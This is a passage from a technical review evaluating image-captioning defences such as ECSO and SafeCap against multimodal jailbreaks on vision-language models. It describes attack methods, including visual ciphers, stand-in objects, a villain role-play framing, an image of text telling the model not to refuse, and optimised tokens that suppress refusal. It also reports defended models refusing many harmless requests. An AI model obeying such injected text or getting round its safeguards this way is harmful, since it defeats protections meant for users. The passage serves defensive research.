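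The next table gives attack success rates in per cent when the typed question was harmless and the image carried the harmful request. HADES is a second benchmark, with 750 requests about violence, self-harm, privacy, finance and animals.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | ECSO without check | AdaShield | ShiftDC | CMRM | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HADES | 67.0 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 35.3 |
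| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 67.2 | 26.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 30.1 | 19.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B, HADES | 66.8 | 49.0 | 11.6 | 47.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 62.3 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B, HADES | 67.7 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 57.4 | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B, MM-SafetyBench | 47.7 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 29.6 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

Captioning lowered the attack success rate in every row but was never the best defence, and it beat AdaShield only once. At worst, 49.0% of attacks still succeeded. Wei and colleagues don't separate captions that omitted the harmful request from captions that stated it but still led to a harmful answer, so the reason for these failures is unclear.

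ECSO compared better when the typed question stated the request outright. On LLaVA with the combined images, it cut attack success on HADES from 84.9% to 31.6%, while AdaShield cut it to 29.0%. On MM-SafetyBench, attack success fell to 23.1% with ECSO and 35.3% with AdaShield. JRS-Rem reduced it to 12.4% on HADES and 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Wei and colleagues had an interest in JRS-Rem doing well, and they estimated its correction from HADES examples, although they excluded those prompts from the tests. That concern applies less to their ranking of the older defences.

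Captioning every image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 64.0% to 57.8%, and its MME score from 1754.9 to 1505.9. AdaShield lowered ScienceQA accuracy even more, to 39.5%. Full ECSO, by contrast, left MME almost unchanged in Gou and colleagues' tests because its check spared most questions from captioning. InternVL also had to work from a weaker model's captions. All three models scored exactly 30.1 on MM-Vet with ECSO, which suggests either that the shared captioner limited their scores or that someone copied a number.

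The missing check's effect on safety is harder to predict. Without it, harmful first answers are always replaced, but so are harmless ones, and some of the replacements may be harmful. Wei and colleagues also tested adversarial images, including gradient-optimised ones, but report those results only for JRS-Rem.

### Easy benchmarks and unreliable judges

Guo, Jiao and colleagues had already questioned scores like these in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024). They point out that simple attacks succeed against most undefended models, while simple defences reduce the success of those attacks almost to zero. For example, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate against it from 90.4% to 0%. If both attack and defence are so easy, a near-perfect score may mean that the benchmark contains obvious cases or that the defended model refuses too much.

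Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal by asking defended models to describe safe images and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions with the harmful content removed. Models protected by VLGuard fine-tuning or by AdaShield often refused both. Some of the questions no longer made sense without their images, so the researchers focus on the increase in refusals rather than the absolute rate. They cite ECSO as another defence with strong scores but didn't include it in these tests. The concern that ECSO over-refuses is therefore based on results from other defences, and ECSO's low false-alarm rates on ordinary questions are evidence against that concern. It is still unclear whether ECSO over-refuses harmless questions that look suspicious.

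Guo and colleagues also criticise the many studies that count a response as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They compared this keyword method with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Most values were near zero or negative. They then told models to say "I'm sorry" after answering every question. Measured attack success on FigStep fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions, the apparent refusal rate rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy dropped only slightly, so the models were still answering the questions.

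ECSO's original results are less vulnerable to this trick because Gou and colleagues didn't rely on keywords. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least two of three judges agreed, one of which was a keyword list. Scores differ widely between papers even without a defence. Guo and colleagues report that attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MM-SafetyBench's combined images succeeded 86.9% of the time, while Wei and colleagues report 67.2%. Gou and colleagues' harmless rate implies a success rate of 51.2% on their eight scenarios. The choice of judge and scenarios can change the result about as much as ECSO does.

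Guo and colleagues also ran a test close to the first half of a caption-screening pipeline. They gave text-only models the question, first alone and then with a caption written by Qwen2-VL, and used a keyword list to measure how often the models failed to refuse. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, captions cut Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate from 80.1% to 47.0% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 41.8% to 58.6%. Guo and colleagues say that Qwen2.5 often refused in words that the keyword list missed. Mistral-7B's failure rate fell on MM-SafetyBench but rose on VLGuard, from 20.4% to 42.3% for harmful questions about safe images. Because the keyword list is so unreliable, the experiment doesn't settle how much captions help a text filter.

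These benchmarks are less useful for measuring defences on newer models. Wei and colleagues paired openly harmful typed requests with the combined images. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 2.4% of the time on HADES and 6.0% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 84.9% and 81.4% against the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even a perfect captioning defence could lower the newer model's rates by only a few percentage points.

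### From an average to a worst case

A fixed benchmark measures how often a defence fails on a list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. If $s(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ produces a harmful answer, the benchmark estimates

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i)$$

An attacker doesn't have to draw inputs at random from that list. From the set $A$ of all the inputs they could send, they look for one that comes close to

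$$\max_{x \in A} s(x)$$

which is at least as large as $\bar{s}$ if $A$ includes the benchmark inputs, and may be far larger.

Trying several fixed images for each question can help an attacker. With ECSO, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the MM-SafetyBench questions with generated pictures, 9.7% with written phrases and 13.6% with both. An attacker who tries all three images and needs only one to work would succeed on about 14% of questions if the same ones get harmful answers each time, and about 28% if different ones do. The published averages aren't enough to tell where in this range the rate falls. This attacker hasn't optimised anything or learned how ECSO works.

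Gou and colleagues show one image that other researchers had optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. When MiniGPT-4 received this image, it answered harmfully, and its caption was a hostile tirade instead of a description. ECSO's final step still produced a refusal. The example shows that an adversarial image can corrupt the caption without defeating the whole pipeline, but it covers only one image and one question, and the image was optimised against the model, not ECSO.

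Low scores for a defence are more conclusive than high ones. HADES attacks succeed 49.0% of the time against ShareGPT4V when captions replace the images, so an attacker who reuses the benchmark can do at least that well against the same setup. ECSO's 90.3% harmless rate on written phrases gives no comparable guarantee, because it doesn't measure performance on phrases or images outside the test.

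## Harmful requests that survive an accurate caption

A captioning defence can fail even when the captioner describes the image correctly. The caption may mention something harmful in plain words, and the text model may comply anyway. The caption and the question may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The image may also contain symbols or stand-in objects that the captioner describes literally, leaving the text model to infer what they mean. An attacker who relies on any of these failures doesn't have to optimise pixels or know the captioner's weights, and a more accurate captioner won't necessarily help.

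Few researchers have tested captioning against harmful requests that survive an accurate caption. One group ran ECSO on pictures of weapons and similar content, and another replaced images with captions in a test of everyday hazards. The experiments with symbols and stand-in objects included no captioning defence, so any conclusion about captioning there is an inference from what a caption would keep or lose.

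### When the text model complies anyway

Captioning leaves the text model to refuse harmful requests. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much safety depends on that model. The researchers collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had LLaVA-NeXT caption each one. They then told models to describe the harmful content from either the caption or the picture. The table gives the share of inputs for which the model avoided a toxic response, as judged by LLaMA-2-7B and averaged over the seven categories.

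| Language model given the caption | Result | Vision-language model given the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 75.9% | Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.8% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.5% | InstructBLIP | 0.4% |

Captions helped every model, but Mistral and Vicuna still complied most of the time. All three language models worked from the same captions, so caption quality can't explain the gap between them. However, the criterion is strict enough to count both a photograph of a man drinking beer and an ordinary description of it as toxic, so these figures overstate how often the models did anything dangerous.

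Xu and colleagues also ran ECSO on the pictures. It avoided a toxic response least often for blood (7.45% of the time) and most often for knives (28.59%). In every category it did worse than Mistral did from captions alone. This may be because a description of a knife doesn't look harmful and would often pass the harm check.

Ma and colleagues kept the captions fixed and replaced the text model, Qwen3-4B, with the larger Qwen3-14B. This raised the average safety score from 39.62 to 44.34, with gains on all five benchmarks. In one example, a model correctly described a pistol and a website that resembled a black market, then explained how to buy the pistol there. The accurate description wasn't enough to trigger a refusal. However, the model still had the images in its input, so the example isn't purely a failure of text safety.

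### When the harm is in the combination

Suppose a user sends a photograph with the question "I've just taken one of these. What's the quickest way to drive to the coast?" The captioner writes "a packet of sleeping tablets beside a glass of water". Neither the question nor the caption is harmful on its own, but together they describe someone about to drive after taking a sleeping tablet. A safe answer would advise against driving.

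A caption filter would pass this caption because there is nothing wrong with a packet of tablets. Giving the filter the question as well would help only if it could connect the two. In an image-replacing pipeline, the downstream model receives the caption and the question as text, which gives it every fact it needs, but it still has to infer the danger. ECSO might never write the caption, because its first answer would be a driving route, which looks innocuous unless the harm check connects it with the tablets in the photograph.

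An accurate caption can also be too general to show the danger. "A packet of tablets" would omit the name of the medicine, which is the only sign of danger. A query-aware captioner is more likely to include it.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such cases. The images come from social media or ordinary users and show nothing explicitly harmful, and the text contains no abuse and doesn't openly encourage anything illegal or dangerous. The researchers wrote 167 cases by hand in nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and crime. Another 102 cases, made with help from GPT-4o, turned out to be easier, so the main results use the handmade set. GPT-4V's safety filter rated about 95% of the inputs as safe, and Gemini's rated about 96% as safe, which suggests that a filter looking for harmful words in a caption would also pass most of them.

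Human judges scored answers from 15 models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4V did best, with 53.29% of its answers safe, and the median for the other models was 23.65%. The researchers also scored the answers for usefulness, because someone who has taken a sleeping tablet needs a warning, not just a refusal.

To explain the failures, the researchers labelled each case by the abilities it required: combining the picture with the text, knowing relevant facts or norms, and reasoning about consequences. Models that were poor at combining the two inputs also did poorly on knowledge and reasoning. Captioning could make the inputs easier to combine by putting both into text, but it doesn't teach the model that sleeping tablets impair driving. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports two recurring failures in newer work on this problem.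 Models either overlook the risky detail in the image or fail to use it when deciding whether a request is safe. A caption that names the detail addresses the first failure but may not do much to help the model use that detail in its decision.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) states more formally that the image and the text each carry low risk alone, so a correct response has to depend on both together. A filter that receives only the caption has half the input, so it can't meet this condition however well it classifies captions.

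The SIUO paper didn't test captions. The closest direct evidence comes from *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which presents a benchmark of safety in daily life whose questions deliberately leave out what the image shows. On a subset of 400 cases, replacing the images with captions didn't improve results for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B and improved them by only about 4.75% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The paper contrasts this with the gains reported for ECSO and attributes the difference to captions that missed small visual details. If so, many of these failures came from incomplete captions rather than from the text model failing to recognize a danger that the caption described. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and it didn't test ECSO's full procedure.

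### Using captions in training instead

Xu and colleagues developed an alternative called Text-Guided Alignment, or TGA, which uses captions while training the vision-language model. It makes the internal vectors for an image resemble those for its caption, so that the refusals learned on text should apply to the image as well. During training, the model also receives a related text retrieved from a database. At layer $j$, let $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ be the average vectors for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. TGA adds this loss at every layer to the ordinary training loss:

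$$-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{-\left(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j)\right)}\right)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text.

On SIUO, 30.77% of TGA's answers were safe, compared with 21.56% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22.16% for the 13B version, so more than two thirds of TGA's answers were still unsafe. The method probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. TGA uses Mistral as its language model while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, and Mistral was already the safer of the two in the caption experiment. The set of questions may also have differed slightly, since 30.77% isn't a possible share of 167 cases, while the two LLaVA figures are.

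The researchers also tested how caption errors affect TGA. They trained it on 100,000 examples after replacing some captions with others or deleting information from them. On average, it avoided toxic responses to harmful pictures 18.57% of the time with no added errors, 18.25% with errors in a tenth of the captions, and 17.03% with errors in a fifth.

This is reassuring about training but is weak evidence about a captioning defence in use. Training averages over many examples, so correct captions can outweigh a few wrong ones. When a pipeline captions a live request, an error affects that request directly, and an attacker can choose images that cause errors. The test also used openly harmful pictures, so it doesn't measure how caption errors affect SIUO.

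### Symbols and stand-in objects

An attacker can also send a picture whose literal contents are harmless but which the model can decode. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested four ways of doing this:

- A visual cipher represents the words of a request as symbols, with a key that lets the model read them.
- Object replacement puts a harmless object where a dangerous one would normally be, and the surrounding scene suggests the original.
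- Text replacement changes a harmful word on something like a book cover, leaving the design to suggest what it used to say.
- A visual riddle leads the model to a forbidden concept through a series of analogies, each harmless by itself.

The typed prompt told the model to work out the meaning and then carry out the task. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if a panel of three language models judged the answer clear, useful and on task. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the six models attacked.

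The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for the pictures and for text versions of the same ideas. In most rows, a request counts as successful if any of five attempts worked. In the riddle rows, it counts as successful if any combination of the prepared riddles worked. Both replacement attacks have the same text version, which changes a word in a sentence.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
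|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, picture | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Cipher, text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Replaced object, picture | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Replaced text, picture | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Replaced word, text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Riddle, picture | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
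| Riddle, text | 39.6 | 67.9 | Not given | 24.5 | 51.6 | 62.3 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images. They emphasise the cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked 40.9% of the time as a picture and 10.7% as text. On a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. According to the conference's lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, the model refused the text version 89% of the time, but that figure must also include incomplete answers and misunderstandings of the task.

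The picture worked better than the text in 11 of the table's 23 comparisons, but the riddles always worked better as text. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the pictures being more ambiguous, and found that models misunderstood them more often. They warn that some attacks may fail because the models are poor at visual reasoning, in which case better models could be more vulnerable.

The text versions suggest what would happen if a captioner transcribed a coded picture faithfully. Removing the picture might help Claude Haiku 4.5 resist the cipher, but the text cipher still succeeded 89.3% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. For the riddles, a faithful caption might make the attack succeed more often. The comparison is only rough, because the researchers wrote the text versions directly instead of captioning the pictures, and because ECSO's final prompt would add a safety instruction.

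Whether the hidden request survives depends on the kind of caption. "A grid of coloured shapes and words" is accurate but loses the cipher, while a full transcription of the symbols and the key preserves it. A captioner that decodes the message and states it plainly gives the text model an explicit request that it can refuse, so an interpreted caption could be safer than a literal one. ECSO's captioner might do this, because its prompt includes the user's instructions to decode the picture. With stand-in objects, a short caption would name the harmless object and omit the scene that gives it meaning, while a detailed one might keep enough of the scene for the downstream model to infer what the object stands for.

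Caption screening looks weaker against harmful requests encoded in symbols or objects. If the captioner describes these literally, the caption contains no harmful words for the filter to find, but the downstream model can still decode the picture.

Checking the answer is more promising, because the attack is only useful if the answer is harmful in plain language. Azulay and colleagues found that a small text classifier flagged most of the harmful answers to the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. ECSO's harm check also judges the answer, so it might catch many of these attacks. But if ECSO then wrote a caption that preserved the code, the downstream model could decode the request and give a harmful answer again.

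*Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack. Multi-Modal Linkage puts a disguised request in the picture and uses the typed prompt to help the model recover it. The prompt also presents the task as part of a video game about a villain. With the four basic disguises, the best success rates against GPT-4o were between 97.80% and 99.07% on three benchmarks. The 99.40% in the paper's abstract comes from a further disguise that the researchers tried later. The attack succeeded less often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with best rates of 45.73% to 69.40% for the basic disguises.

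In a test on GPT-4o, the older FigStep attack succeeded 34.0% of the time. Disguising the request raised this to 75.2%, and adding the story without the disguise raised it to 89.8%. A captioning defence leaves the typed story in place, so the model might still not refuse even if the caption fully undid the disguise.

Captioning would probably affect the disguises differently. Some pictures contain mirrored text, which a captioner might turn back into a plain harmful request. Others use harmless words in place of harmful ones, and an accurate caption would copy those words exactly. The downstream model could then recover the harmful request, because it would also have the typed instructions for restoring the original words.

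Wang and colleagues tested the defensive prompt AdaShield on GPT-4o, but they didn't test a captioning defence. They placed AdaShield at different points around the attack prompt. Attacks with substituted words still succeeded 79.8% to 87.8% of the time, and those with mirrored text 38.2% to 59.2%. The researchers acknowledge that checking the output could stop their attack, because the attack doesn't hide the harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues studied a related attack on ECSO, in which the encoded request is in the typed text and the image is unrelated.

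### SafeCap's reward for useful captions

If captions fail because they leave out what the text model needs, one reply is to train the captioner to include it. SafeCap, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a vision-language model to write a caption $c$ and then an answer $a$ to the question $q$. During training, a separate text model, Qwen3-4B, reads the caption and the question and writes its own answer $a_f$. Its weights stay fixed, and it never receives the image. The reward for the caption is

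$$R_{\text{cap}} = g(q, a, a_f)\; u(c)$$

$u(c)$ scores the amount of concrete detail in the caption from 0 to 5. The factor $g$ is 1 if both answers identify a risk, or if neither identifies one and neither gives unsafe advice. Otherwise it is 0. In the sleeping-tablet example, the vision-language model might warn against driving but write a caption that mentions only "a packet of tablets". The text model would then probably give directions without a warning, so $g$ would be 0 and the caption would get no reward. If the caption named the medicine, the text model could give the same warning.

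The reward measures agreement more than correctness. Two models that both refuse a harmless question also agree, and the caption can earn full marks. A second reward therefore scores the vision-language model's own answer:

$$R_{\text{ans}} = u(a)\,\gamma^{h(a)}$$

Usefulness $u(a)$ and harm $h(a)$ both range from 0 to 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.35. A fully useful answer receives a reward of 5 if its harm score is 0, but only about 0.61 if its harm score is 2. An unhelpful refusal receives little reward, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The model receives a third reward for following the caption-then-answer format.

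The table gives average scores on five safety benchmarks, where higher is safer.

| Qwen3.5 model | Answer without a caption, untrained | Caption then answer, untrained | Caption then answer, SafeCap | Gain with captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, instruction-tuned | 51.22 | 41.99 | 45.98 | 4.0 |
| 2B, base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 45.40 | 3.7 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.00 | 50.43 | 57.06 | 6.6 |
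| 4B, base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 59.39 | 19.0 |

The gains of 3.7 to 19.0 points are measured against the same models writing captions before training. For the instruction-tuned models, asking for a caption had itself lowered safety. Training brought the 4B model back to about its safety level without captions and left the 2B model below that level. Only for the base models did SafeCap clearly improve on the untrained model both with and without captions.

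About half of the 19-point gain comes from FigStep, where a caption only has to copy the instruction written in the image. The 4B base model's FigStep score rose from 35.80 to 84.00. Results were mixed when the harm depends on a combination of inputs. On MIS-Test, where the danger comes from several images together, the same model's score rose from 14.44 to 36.32. On MSSBench, which tests whether a model can tell safe situations from unsafe ones, its score fell from 52.91 to 49.29.

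SafeCap training didn't reliably make the captions themselves safer. When Qwen3-4B answered from the 4B base model's captions without the image, as it would in a pipeline that replaces images with captions, its average safety score fell from 42.80 with captions written before the training to 39.62 with captions written after it. In a test that removed one reward at a time, dropping the caption reward lowered the safety of the trained model's own answers by 2.5 points, while dropping the answer reward lowered it by 6.5. Much of SafeCap's benefit therefore seems to come from training the answers.

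Ma and colleagues didn't test SafeCap on adversarially optimised images. All five safety benchmarks are fixed collections that predate it. The reward provides no obvious protection against such images, because the models that score the captions never receive the image, so a detailed but false caption can earn the full 5 points for detail. If the vision-language model's answer matches that caption, the two answers agree and the reward doesn't penalise the falsehood. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward alone can't detect factual errors. They checked outputs by hand during training and noticed no systematic fabrication, but an attacker would choose images unlike those in the training set. Because the image stays in the model's input, a white-box attacker could also optimise it directly for a harmful answer, whether or not the caption was accurate.

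## Tests designed to defeat a captioning defence

The most direct test of this kind is in Zhang and colleagues' August 2026 study of decoy images. They ran ECSO on commercial models and designed two attacks against its later steps. The paper is mostly about the surprising finding that ECSO did almost nothing against disguised harmful requests sent as text, but stopped most of them when an unrelated image was attached. The reason for that finding affects how much we can learn from the adaptive attacks.

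### An unrelated image switches the defence on

Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised each one in two ways. One disguise spreads the words of the request through a code-completion task, so that the target model reassembles them and writes its answer as code. For the other, a language model rewrites the request as a problem in formal logic. The researchers entered each disguised request as text, once by itself and once with a decoy, a narrow white image containing a typed sentence about a mountain landscape.

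The table gives attack success rates with ECSO running, in per cent, as scored by the model gpt-5-nano.

| Model | Code task, no image | Code task, decoy | Logic problem, no image | Logic problem, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash | 79 | 32 | 67 | 27 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 68 | 21 | 55 | 26 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 83 | 10 | 59 | 13 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 68 | 4 | 62 | 4 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 41 |

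Anthropic's content filter returned empty responses to most of the code tasks, so Claude's first two figures don't measure ECSO. All the other drops were statistically significant. The largest was 73 points, on gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

On gemini-2.0-flash, the decoy image and ECSO each had little effect alone, but together they cut the success rate on code tasks from 80% to 32%. The rate was 80% with only the image and 79% with only ECSO.

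Zhang and colleagues propose that ECSO takes a different path when an image is present. They call this a hypothesis because they can't inspect the vendors' systems, but they ran ECSO themselves, outside those systems, through a series of calls to each model. According to a worked example in their appendix, their version immediately returns the first answer when a request has no image, with no harm check or second attempt.

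The 83% success rate on gemini-2.5-flash-lite is therefore for an effectively undefended model, and the 10% is the rate with ECSO switched on. Gou and colleagues designed ECSO for questions about images, so skipping it for text alone is reasonable. But this means the paper's main comparison is between having the defence off and having it on, which makes the result much less surprising.

### The caption probably wasn't what helped

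The mountain decoy showed nothing relevant to the request. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain white square, which worked about as well. With ECSO on gemini-2.0-flash, code tasks succeeded 31% of the time with the white square and 32% with the mountain text. For logic problems, the rates were 19% and 27%. A photograph of a rabbit also lowered the success rate on every model, except on Claude's code tasks, where the rate was already zero.

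An accurate caption of a white square gives the downstream model no information about the request, so the improvement must have come from other parts of ECSO, most likely the harm check and the second request, which asks for a harmless and ethical answer. Results for SAGE, another defence in the study, make this more plausible. SAGE puts the typed request inside instructions to look for hidden harm before answering. It uses no image or caption, yet it cut the success rate for code tasks on gemini-2.0-flash from 80% to 4%.

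A bigger problem is that in the appendix's worked example, the attacker sends code, but the harm check, the captioning prompt and the final prompt all contain the original HarmBench request in plain words. A real defence would have only the code. If the experiments followed the example, ECSO received the request already decoded, and the final step tested whether a model refuses an openly harmful question when told to be harmless.

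The example doesn't prove that this happened throughout. The researchers reconstructed parts of it from their templates, and the label "original query" in those templates could also refer to the disguised text. The final refusal is a recorded output that names the forbidden activity in plain words, but the model could have worked out the activity from the code.

Zhang and colleagues do not report two control experiments that would help to show whether captioning made ECSO safer. One would run the harm check and second request on typed text alone, without a caption. The other would put the disguised request in every prompt. Their results are therefore direct evidence about one version of ECSO but weak evidence that captioning helped.

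They also tested three open-weight models, from the InternVL3, Pixtral and Qwen families, without a vendor's moderation layer. One test used semantic camouflage, which hides the request in ordinary language instead of code or symbols. With ECSO running, adding a decoy lowered the success rate from 32% to 17% on InternVL3, from 41% to 27% on Pixtral and from 43% to 23% on Qwen. Hidden filtering by a vendor can't explain those drops. On Qwen, though, the decoy also lowered the rate from 43% to 19% with no defence running, so ECSO added nothing there.

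### More refusals of harmless requests

A developer could attach a decoy to every text request to turn ECSO on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. With a decoy attached, the models refused between 20% and 79% of them, 10 to 67 percentage points more than without it.

The image itself seems to cause most of the refusals. On gemini-2.0-flash, the refusal rate with the mountain decoy was 79% without a defence and 81% with ECSO. The rates with the white square were lower, at 62% and 64%. (The paper's discussion puts the undefended rate with a decoy at 88%, which doesn't match the 79% in its appendix.) With the same decoy, the undefended model's success rate on disguised code tasks was still 80%, so a test that used only harmful requests would not have revealed the problem.

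The researchers suggest attaching a decoy only when a detector recognises a disguised request. This kept refusals of harmless requests at their usual level, but the detector caught only 12% to 16% of the logic problems. If it caught 16% of them at random on gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the overall success rate would be about 52%, compared with 59% with no decoys and 13% with a decoy on every request.

### Putting an instruction in the caption

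For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini and 50 requests for each disguise. In one attack, which needs no pixel optimisation, the attacker replaces the decoy with an image of text that claims the request is part of an authorised evaluation and tells the model not to refuse. An accurate captioner would copy this text into the caption, which ECSO then gives to the downstream model as a hint.

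The other attack tries to make the answer look innocent to the harm check. It adds a typed preamble with instructions to begin the answer with a harmless sentence and leave out warnings.

The next table gives the attack success rates with Wilson 95% intervals, which show the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 requests.

| Condition | Code task | 95% interval | Logic problem | 95% interval |
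|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no image | 78% | 65–87% | 62% | 48–74% |
| ECSO with a decoy | 6% | 2–16% | 10% | 4–21% |
| ECSO, instruction in the image | 24% | 14–37% | 12% | 6–24% |
| ECSO, typed preamble | 8% | 3–19% | 0% | 0–7% |
| ECSO, both attacks | 2% | 0–10% | 0% | 0–7% |

On code tasks, the instruction in the image raised the number of successes from three (6%) to twelve (24%). The intervals for these rates overlap slightly, but comparing results on the same requests is a more sensitive test. If both conditions used the same 50 requests, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.035, depending on how many of the original three successes were among the twelve. The image therefore probably helped the attacker. On logic problems it added only one success, which could easily be due to chance.

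Zhang and colleagues inspected the twelve successes and found that most were code scaffolds, which had the expected program structure but not the harmful content. They conclude that the attack's real success rate is below 24%. This conclusion is fair, but the 78% success rate without the defence probably includes many scaffolds too.

When they re-scored the main experiment with a stricter judge, gpt-4o-mini's success rate on code tasks fell from 68% to 17% without an image, and from 4% to 0% with a decoy. If the undefended rate of 78% in the adaptive test fell in the same proportion as the no-image rate, it would be about 20%, or ten of the 50 requests. If two or three of the twelve were real successes, they would be 20% to 30% of the undefended total, compared with about 31% under the original judge. A stricter judge would therefore lower the absolute rates but might not make the attack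 look much weaker relative to having no defence.

### Did the instruction work through the caption?

The instruction was in the image from the start, so it could have influenced the first answer before ECSO wrote any caption. It could also have influenced the harm check if the image was still in the input at that step. The success formula given earlier counts both harmful first answers that pass the check and harmful replacement answers, and the published 24% doesn't separate the two.

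The scaffolds suggest that the first route mattered. Zhang and colleagues report that in typical successes the model announces completed code, which is how it would answer the disguised request. If the final prompt contained the plain request, as in the worked example, there was no code to complete at that stage, so these responses were almost certainly first answers that passed the harm check, and the caption played no part. If the final prompt contained the disguised request, they could have come from either route.

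On code tasks, the combined attack did worse than either attack alone. It succeeded in one of 50 attempts (2%), and the model refused 46 times. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive order not to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image containing the same order succeeded twelve times without the preamble. Combining the two must have made the model more likely to refuse. A competent attacker would drop the preamble, so the 2% success rate reflects a poor combination rather than the defence's strength against a joint attack.

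A developer could try to weaken instructions in captions by marking the caption as untrusted text from an image. This may not work, since Wu and colleagues found in their web-agent experiments that a similar warning in the system prompt did not reduce the effect of their captioner attack. However, ECSO's downstream model also has a separate instruction to answer harmlessly, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a warning about the caption would help further.

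### Attacks missing from the test

Sending the disguised request without an image is an easier way to attack this version of ECSO than either adaptive attack. The first answer then goes straight to the user. Attaching a decoy to every request prevents this but causes many refusals. If a decoy is attached only when a detector fires, disguised requests that the detector misses can still bypass the defence.

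Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attack that puts the disguised request inside the image. An example with SAGE shows why this matters. They put SAGE's instructions in the system prompt, with a slot for the text the model should analyse. When the disguised request was an image of text, the slot received only a bland typed instruction to follow the image. In that example, gemini-2.5-flash-lite gave a harmful answer, though it had refused the same disguised request as typed text.

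ECSO might still catch the harmful answer. But its harm check and final prompt would contain the bland sentence as the user's question, so the request itself would have to come from the caption. As with the visual ciphers, a vague caption would lose the request, while a complete transcription could lead the text model to give the harmful answer again. Zhang and colleagues found that disguised requests were often less successful as images when there was no defence, but this doesn't show how ECSO would handle them.

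The adaptive test also did not include images optimised against ECSO's first answer, harm check or captioning prompt. The earlier experiments on captioners show that white-box attackers can obtain target captions from images that look ordinary. The attacker in this test used one readable message and did not revise it after failures.

### Stronger attacks on related defences

One failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a better attack would also fail. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) gives an example from text-only models. JBShield checks a model's internal vectors for one signal of toxic content and another of a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the model's safety training). It flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its designers had tested it with an attack modified to weaken the toxic signal, and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B.

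Derya and Sunar developed their attack in three stages, using the weaknesses of each version to design the next. The final version adds to the harmful request a string of tokens optimised to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal while keeping JBShield's toxicity score low. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both signals, so the attacker only has to suppress one. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full system, which adds a step to mitigate the effect of flagged prompts, the success rate reached 30.7%.

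The evidence from JBShield bears only indirectly on captioning, since JBShield receives no images. But ECSO also depends on a single decision, its harm check. Zhang and colleagues tried only one preamble against that check, so their low success rate is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve after several rounds of improvement.

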